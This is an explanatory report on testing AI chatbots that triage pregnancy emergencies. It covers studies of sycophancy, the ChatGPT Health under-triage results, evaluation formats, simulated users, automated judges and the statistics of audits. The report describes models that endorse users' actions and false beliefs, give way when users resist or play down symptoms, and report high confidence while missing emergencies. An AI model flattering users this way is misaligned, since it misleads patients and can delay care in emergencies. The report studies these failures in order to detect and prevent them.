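Companies often train chatbots on the replies that users prefer. A woman who doesn't want to travel at night may well prefer to hear that she can wait, and she gives her rating before anyone knows whether the advice was safe.

The strongest evidence concerns conflicts between people, not illness. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. It also reported three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either an agreeable model or one that could disagree. Those with the agreeable model ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the agreeable replies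 as better, trusted them more and were more inclined to use the model again.

Nobody in these experiments was deciding whether to go to hospital, and a frightened patient might value a blunt answer. But users who minimise their symptoms are like the participants in that they want approval for a course of action they already prefer. A model trained on such ratings would learn to give that approval.

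Training for a friendly manner can do similar damage. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on tasks with serious consequences rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the problem was worse when users expressed vulnerability. The warm models were also 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026). When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one began by calling coughing "an interesting response" (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026).

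Health services still have good reasons to sound kind, because staff have scolded many poor women. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm or neutral style made no significant difference to how agreeable content affected people's judgement. The danger seems to come from how warmth training changes the content. A service can avoid this by having clinicians write the urgent advice in a kind tone and keeping that wording fixed.

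PROMPTS used ratings of this sort in a two-week comparison of TRIM-AI with the older system, on 5,323 messages. It measured success by how many women replied "Yes" when asked whether the automatic answer had helped. A "Yes" also closed the case. This is a fair way to check whether a reply about ultrasound scans was on topic. But a woman with a dangerous headache who gets general advice about headaches might also reply "Yes", and then nobody would contact her. For danger signs, a better signal is what a clinician found when examining the woman, or a nurse's review if she never arrived.

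### Who decides what is urgent

Every method above needs labels showing which messages were emergencies. Help-desk agents labelled the messages for TRIM-AI, nurses labelled them for Ngao and colleagues, and a language model labelled most of IDinsight's training data. Zhang and colleagues had nearly a million more messages labelled by Jacaranda's old software, but they ignored those labels because training on them would have taught TRIM-AI to imitate the software it was replacing.

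People also disagree with one another. At Noora, two clinicians independently labelled 769 messages and agreed on 83% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Noora's clinicians scored 0.626, and the nurses in the study by Ngao and colleagues scored 0.75 on a sample.

Noora settled disagreements by using the senior clinician's label. This is quick and consistent, but one person decided about 130 of the labels. If that clinician rarely treats swollen legs as urgent, any system tuned to those labels will do the same, and the test will count this as correct. Another option is to keep the disagreement, so that if two of three clinicians call a message urgent, developers train the model towards a score of 67%. But that score measures clinicians' opinions rather than the patient's risk. Three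 clinicians might all agree that a headache is probably harmless and still disagree about whether to send the woman in. To calibrate a score as a risk, a service needs to know what was wrong with the patients.

When annotators disagree about a message, the message often leaves something out. Khullar and colleagues used a "too vague" label, which lets a model learn to ask a question instead of copying someone's guess. Removing difficult cases makes the data cleaner but teaches the model less. *RubricsTree* (2026) trains only on criteria that physicians strongly agreed on, such as emergency referral. That gives a reliable reward for clear emergencies, but no guidance on the cases that clinicians find hard.

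Hospital triage rules don't solve the problem, because they assume that someone can see the patient. *KinyaMed* quotes a manual under which a convulsion counts only if the child has it during triage or in the waiting area. If a mother writes that her son had a fit last night, it would not count. Hospital records are also flawed. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* cites studies in which US nurses assigned the wrong urgency to some patients and treated Black and Hispanic patients differently. A model trained on such records would learn those differences as if they were medically justified.

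In a live service, nurses produce new labels every day by correcting the software. Noora doesn't assume these corrections are right, because nurses make them in a hurry and sometimes depart from the protocol. The corrections may also be one-sided, since a false alarm is easier to notice than a missed emergency. A service that retrains only on corrected alarms will train its model to raise fewer alarms, so the training data should also include a random sample of "routine" messages that clinicians have checked.

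## Testing whether a system escalates when it should

Before an assistant answers real patients, someone has to check that it escalates the right ones. Small choices in the design of a test can greatly change the result. In one example, the same models appeared to miss either 17% or 50% of the same four emergencies, depending on how the researchers worded the cases and collected the replies.

### The ChatGPT Health study

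OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and within weeks reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested it within days of the launch. They wrote 60 cases, and three physicians assigned each case a level of care: at home (A), within weeks (B), within 24 to 48 hours (C) or in an emergency department now (D). For half the cases, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

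The researchers sent each case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. That made 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to reply with one letter, and the prompt told it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

The best-known result is that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 responses. All 64 came from four cases covering two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. After a reviewer questioned the small sample, the researchers added four textbook emergencies:

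| Under-triaged responses | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The rate is 17% across all six illnesses. Neither figure shows how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers picked. Its explanations are more informative. In the asthma case, it mentioned a raised carbon dioxide level, an early sign that breathing is failing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It did well when the danger was already obvious, but badly when the patient was still getting worse.

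It also sent people for care too often. Among cases where physicians thought the patient could stay at home, it sent 34% for care when the message included test results and 95% when the message described only symptoms. The 95% figure matters more for a village phone service, where hardly anyone has test results to type in.

### What the odds ratio of 11.7 means

The study's other widely reported result is that a comment playing down the symptoms strongly affected the advice, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This applies only to the cases with two acceptable answers. The advice changed in 32 of 240 responses with such a comment and 8 of 240 without one, which is four times as often. The odds ratio is larger because it compares versions of the same case, and most cases never changed.

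The changes also went both ways, with only 21 of the 40 towards less urgent care, according to the published peer reviews of the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. When either C or D was acceptable, 99.5% of all responses stayed within that range. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 15 of 112 responses with the comment and 20 of 112 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

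The study therefore shows that a remark with no medical content can make advice less stable in borderline cases. It is weak evidence that such a remark persuades the model not to treat an emergency as one. The remark also came in the only message, whereas *SIM-UT*'s simulated users argued over several turns, which is when the Kenyan and South African assistants gave in.

A smaller test in the same study found a more worrying inconsistency. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show users at risk of suicide a banner with a crisis line's number. For a patient who had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the message that left out the patient's test results and in none of the 16 that included them. A team that had tested only one kind of message would have concluded that the banner always worked or never did.

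### The same cases in four formats

People don't normally ask a chatbot to answer with a single letter. So in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 original cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. Each format used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice with the same facts, and asked for either a single letter or an ordinary reply. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the ordinary replies into letters.

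| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, ordinary reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, ordinary reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The overall scores differ by less than six points, while under-triage of the emergencies triples. When the cases were in the patient's wording, every ordinary reply that counted as under-triage had recommended care at level C, usually the same day. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to check. The scoring models had instructions to ignore such conditions and score the main recommendation, so they scored this advice as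 C.

By a keyword count, 60% of ordinary replies in the patient's wording made escalation depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. A test that stops after one message can't show how the model would respond to the patient's answer.

An assistant can score better in ordinary replies than when it has to choose a lettered answer. In a separate experiment with an asthma case of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran each model 25 times per format. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter 4 times but recommended emergency care in all 25 ordinary replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter but also recommended emergency care in all 25 ordinary replies. Because the format can raise or lower a score, nobody can adjust a score from one format to predict the score in another. A service has to test its assistant in the format that users will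 see.

### What survives the replication

The 52% figure shouldn't be read as a general rate of missed emergencies. But the replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health escalates reliably, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get access to it in Australia and tested other models.

The asthma case with test results is the strongest remaining evidence against the product. All six models chose the emergency department in both runs of the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health chose a lower level of care in 13 of 16 versions. The difference may come from the model behind the product, which the study's log lists as a version of GPT-5-mini. ChatGPT Health also gave different answers to versions of one ketoacidosis case with identical medical facts, which is a fault under any scoring scheme.

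The asthma case without test results is harder to judge. Nearly every model in every format rated it below an emergency, and the physician who checked the replication did not agree with the original study's classification of it as an emergency. That physician also considered same-day care safe in the two sampled replies about these emergencies. The three physicians in the original study had agreed very closely with one another, but a panel can be consistent and still apply a standard that another competent doctor would reject.

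There is a good case for using the stricter score for low-literacy users. A woman who has no glucose meter meets the condition "or you cannot check", so the reply's instruction to go now applies to her, but she will know that only if she reads to the end and works it out. The word "today" is also ambiguous late in the evening. Testers can address both problems by asking what a particular user would do after reading the reply, at a stated hour and with the equipment she has.

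Mount Sinai's team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health and to add children's cases and languages other than English.

### Later tests

*CARE-Bench* (August 2026) avoids the single-message problem by revealing a case in up to three steps. At each step, the model can ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary visit or recommend urgent care. Eleven models replied to 269 such steps in their own words, and GPT-5.5 classified each reply as one of the four actions.

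With no special instructions, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4 out of 100 on macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four actions. A brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented raised the scores of ten of the eleven models, and the range rose to between 46.9 and 63.4. Even with that instruction, the models tended to recommend care too early. When the right action was to ask a question, only 33.5% of their replies did so.

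In an example from *CARE-Bench*, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" and ChatGPT replied with self-care tips, a long list of reasons to call an ambulance and, at the end, four questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a conditional plan a defensible first reply, but *CARE-Bench* counts such a mixture as a failure to make the next step clear. That seems right for a dizzy person who reads slowly. The benchmark's labels are open to question, though, because the human reviewers were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee.

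Newer models may do better on all of these tests, but asking a model how sure it is won't reveal its mistakes. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared versions of the same case, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not predict whether it was right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

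### Written cases and real questions

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, has emergency referral as one of its main themes. According to the published reviews of the ChatGPT Health study, 262 physicians listed kinds of situation, software turned these into conversations, and physicians classified how urgent the emergency ones were. A model earns points for each criterion its reply meets. This covers far more situations than 60 cases can, and it lets the model answer in its own words. But a total score can hide a failure to escalate. If telling a bleeding woman to go now is worth 10 points and clarity and kindness are worth 5 each, a clear, kind reply that tells her to rest still gets half the points.

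Invented cases also tend to state the important facts, while real questions show what people ask about and what they leave out. A study in Rwanda collected real questions from 101 community health workers. But a health worker has some training and may have examined the patient, so her question will usually contain more information than a mother's message would.

Testing on real messages also requires a lot of labelling. If 2% of messages are urgent, a team has to label 15,000 to find 300 emergencies. Most services will need both real messages to measure false alarms and a collection of emergencies, drawn from old messages, health workers and mothers, to measure recall.

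### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Bean and colleagues compared exam questions, simulated patients and the trial with British volunteers as ways of testing the same models. For the exam, they picked 236 questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

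In the simulation, a language model took each volunteer's place, read the scenario, consulted the chatbot and answered the same questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the volunteers. Their answers were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong.

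The simulation barely showed which scenarios people find hard, a use it could have had even though it was too optimistic. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better, and the two groups' results for naming a relevant condition were unrelated. These estimates are rough because each chatbot had only ten scenarios, but even their upper limits are well below the 10 points expected from a faithful simulation.

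*SIM-UT* built its simulated users more carefully, but it did not check whether the assistants failed equally often with real users, so the objection still applies to its percentages, though not to the faults it found. If a chat ends because a simulated woman writes "thanks" during an unresolved emergency, it will also end when a real woman does. Each round of simulation took a few hours, while the team estimates that manual testing would have taken weeks. No ethics committee would let testers wait for real haemorrhages to see how the software responds.

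Simulation is therefore useful for finding faults, but it is poor evidence that few remain. A team should fix the faults it finds, then watch real people use the assistant. Participants can act out written emergencies, as Bean's volunteers did, but they should have low literacy, use their own phones and get help from whoever usually helps them.

### How far to trust an automated judge

Clinicians can't read thousands of test replies, so most of these studies use a language model as a judge. Jha and colleagues checked theirs, a version of Gemini, against three maternal-health experts who rated 59 of MATRI's answers. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, in which a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one level.

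| | Judge and experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Quality of communication | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Suitability for the language and culture | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The experts agreed only modestly with each other, so we shouldn't expect the judge to agree with them perfectly. On correctness, the judge's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.29 points on a three-point scale, close to the 0.27 between experts. Kappa can be low despite such small gaps because it discounts chance agreement, which is common when most answers are good and raters call nearly all of them good.

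An invented example shows why the low kappa still matters. Suppose a judge and an expert each mark 10 of 100 answers as bad, but only 4 of these are the same answers. They agree on 88 answers, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is 6/18, or 0.33. The judge has missed six of the ten answers the expert marked as bad.

None of MATRI's 59 answers was an emergency reply. The judge also scored how well MATRI flagged emergencies. The team used those scores to compare designs but did not include them when it checked the judge against experts. An early version of the judge marked answers down for admitting uncertainty, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated Indian guidelines as errors, a bias that would be dangerous in triage. Giving it the guideline passages and asking whether they supported each claim helped considerably.

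In work by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a physician who labelled 24 difficult replies often disagreed with the two judges. The physician then reviewed 15 of them again, separating what each reply recommended from what it should have recommended. The physician agreed with at least one judge on what every reply recommended, but the physician's view of what it should have recommended fell within the original study's accepted range for only 6 of the 15. A judge can therefore extract the advice from a reply, while clinicians decide beforehand what the advice should be. If an assistant sends fixed templates in emergencies, it doesn't need a judge for this, because an ordinary program can record which template was sent.

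Using one model for every role in a test adds another risk. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 ran the triage tool, simulated the patient and judged the result, though people also scored 40 cases. If a model hasn't learned that facial swelling can be a danger sign in pregnancy, its simulated patient may never mention it and its judge won't flag the omission.

Even a fairly good judge can't measure rare failures by itself. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and the judge catches 12 of them but also flags 29 safe ones. It reports 41 unsafe replies, or 4.1%. If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the figure:

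**true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (share of unsafe replies caught − false-flag rate)**

If the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe replies and catches 60% of unsafe ones, the calculation correctly estimates that about 2% of replies are unsafe. But if the team wrongly believes the false-flag rate is 4%, the estimate drops to about 0.2%. It is safer to have clinicians read everything the judge flags and a random sample of what it passes.

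### How many emergencies a test needs

In the English part of Jha and colleagues' test, MATRI escalated all 45 immediate emergencies. That doesn't mean it never misses one. If its true miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no misses in n separate cases is

**(1 − q)ⁿ**

A miss rate is hard to rule out while this chance is above 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately

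**q = 3/n**

Even if a system escalates all 45 emergencies in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 6.7%. At a service with 200 emergencies a day, that rate would mean about 13 missed women a day. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team needs to test about 300 emergencies with no misses, about 475 with one miss, or about 630 with two.

The same calculation applies to an encouraging result in *SIM-UT*. Before repairs, the Indian assistant wrongly admitted 4 of 18 simulated patients who should not have joined the exercise programme or who needed a physiotherapist's review first. After repairs, it wrongly admitted none of 14. The improvement may well be real, but 0 of 14 is compatible with an error rate of about one in five.

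Some good systems will also fail a test of this size. An assistant that misses 0.5% of emergencies is better than the 1% standard, yet it would get through 300 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. One that misses 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. A team that expects a few misses should plan a larger test and decide in advance how many misses to allow.

The formula counts separate cases, and versions of one case are not separate. A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study made this point: if changing the patient's race or gender hardly affects the answer, 960 responses are far fewer than 960 tests. For n responses made up of m versions of each case, the equivalent number of separate cases is

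**n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)**

where ρ is the correlation between answers to versions of the same case. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses to textbook emergencies right, but these were eight cases in 16 versions. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 15 separate cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 20%. MATRI's 135 emergencies likewise came from 45 patient profiles in three languages. That is a good design for comparing languages, but it says less about symptoms that the profiles left out.

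### A test before release

A service could use the following test for each language it offers. The pass marks are examples, and local clinicians should set their own:

| What to test | Material | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Clear emergencies | 300 different messages, including misspelled ones, Roman script and voice notes | No misses, and the reply opens with the instruction to go |
| Same-day cases | 300 different messages | At least 90% told to go today or sooner |
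| Routine questions | 1,000 real messages | No more false alarms than the nurses can handle |
| Objections | Conversations in which the user resists, for every danger sign | The urgency holds, and the assistant helps with the journey |
| Real corrections | "I meant my gums", a baby who now feeds | The assistant checks, then lowers the urgency |
| Handover | Test cases by day and at 2 a.m., with and without a nurse who answers | A named person accepts the case, or the backup starts |
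| Understanding | 30 users who read little | All can say where they would go and when |

If a test has 30 messages for each of ten danger signs, a system could escalate all 30 messages about convulsions and still miss up to 10% of such messages in real use. Similarly, if all 30 users in a test understand the reply, up to a tenth of users like them might not. The results should therefore list the misses for each danger sign as well as in total, and the test should include more messages about the signs that kill fastest than about the others.

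The test should run on the whole service, with the live prompts, translation, speech recognition and routing. Testers should also send each emergency several times, because the assistant's answers may vary. If it catches a message nine times out of ten, a single attempt will usually miss the problem, while ten attempts have a 65% chance of revealing it. These repeats don't count towards the 300.

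The developers shouldn't see the final test messages. Once they have repaired the assistant to handle a message, its success on that message shows only that the repair worked. After a failed test, they need new messages for the next attempt, so a service should collect more emergency messages than it plans to use in one test.

### Auditing the messages that nobody escalated

After release, nurses will notice the false alarms, but someone has to look for missed emergencies among the routine messages.

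In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 messages a day, the assistant treats 8,516 as routine, and 23 of these are emergencies. A clinician who reads 300 of the routine messages at random has a 44% chance of finding none of the emergencies. Reading extra messages from those that came closest to being escalated is more efficient. Suppose the 1,000 routine messages with the highest urgency scores contain 18 of the missed emergencies, and the other 7,516 contain 5. Reading 300 of those 1,000 at random would find about five, and each would count as 3.3 missed emergencies in the estimate of the day's total.

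The second group still needs an audit, because it contains the emergencies that the assistant doesn't recognise at all. Reading 300 of these messages on one day will probably find no missed emergencies, but there could still be up to 75 in the group. Reading 300 a day for a month would cover 9,000 messages, which would contain about six missed emergencies. At 15 seconds a message, both audits together take two and a half hours a day. A smaller service could read fewer messages each day and take longer to get a result.

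The auditors should read the whole conversation without seeing the assistant's label. If they find a woman who may still be in danger, a nurse should phone her immediately, so the audit can't wait until the end of the month. Some emergencies won't be visible in the text. The service can find a few of these by phoning a random sample of users whose messages it treated as routine, and by asking maternity wards whether women who arrived in a serious condition had messaged it first.

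MATRI's team reviews live conversations every week for missed emergencies, unnecessary escalation and technical faults, and records what to change. Jha and colleagues use these reviews to find problems but do not calculate a safety rate from them, because the reviewers' labels are not clinicians' verdicts. A service needs both this kind of review and the random audit, since reviewers who look for interesting failures will find them faster than a random audit would, but can't tell how common they are.

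### Results by language and literacy

The overall miss rate can be low even when the rate for one group is high. If 90% of emergencies are in Hindi with a miss rate of 2%, and 10% are in Assamese with a miss rate of 20%, the overall rate is 3.8%. The audit should take a fixed number of messages from each language and script, even those few people use, and weight the results to get the overall rate.

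Literacy is harder to record, and a reading test at enrolment would put people off. The service could instead ask each user whether she would like messages read aloud and whether someone helps her write. It can then compare women who send voice notes or write through a helper with the rest. It should also compare whether women in each group reached care, because the assistant may recognise an emergency equally well in both groups but send a reply that only one understands.

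A difference in escalation rates between language groups is another warning sign, and it is easy to check without labeled messages. If women at the same stage of pregnancy in two language groups write about as often, but the assistant escalates one group's messages half as often, clinicians should read more of that group's messages. The women in that group may be healthier, or they may be using a word for bleeding that the assistant doesn't recognize.

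### Testing again after every change

A model's behaviour can change when its provider updates it, even if the service has changed nothing. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the textbook emergencies about two weeks after their main cases and could not be sure that ChatGPT Health was still running the same version. *SIM-UT* recommends retesting its repairs after every update to the underlying model, because a prompt that makes one version stick to its urgent advice may not work on the next.

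A service should repeat the release test before it changes the model, the prompt, the routing rules, or the translation or speech software. To detect unannounced changes, it can test the assistant every night on 50 emergency messages that the assistant has always caught. If recall on these messages fell to 90%, the assistant would almost certainly miss at least one the same night. A fall to 99% would usually take a few nights to show.

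To compare an old version with a new one, the team should run both on the same messages and read every case where they differ. Suppose each catches 295 of 300 emergencies, but the new version misses five that the old one caught, all involving babies who had stopped feeding. Recall hasn't changed, but the new version has a fault that will affect one kind of patient every time. The service should keep the old version running until someone has fixed the fault.
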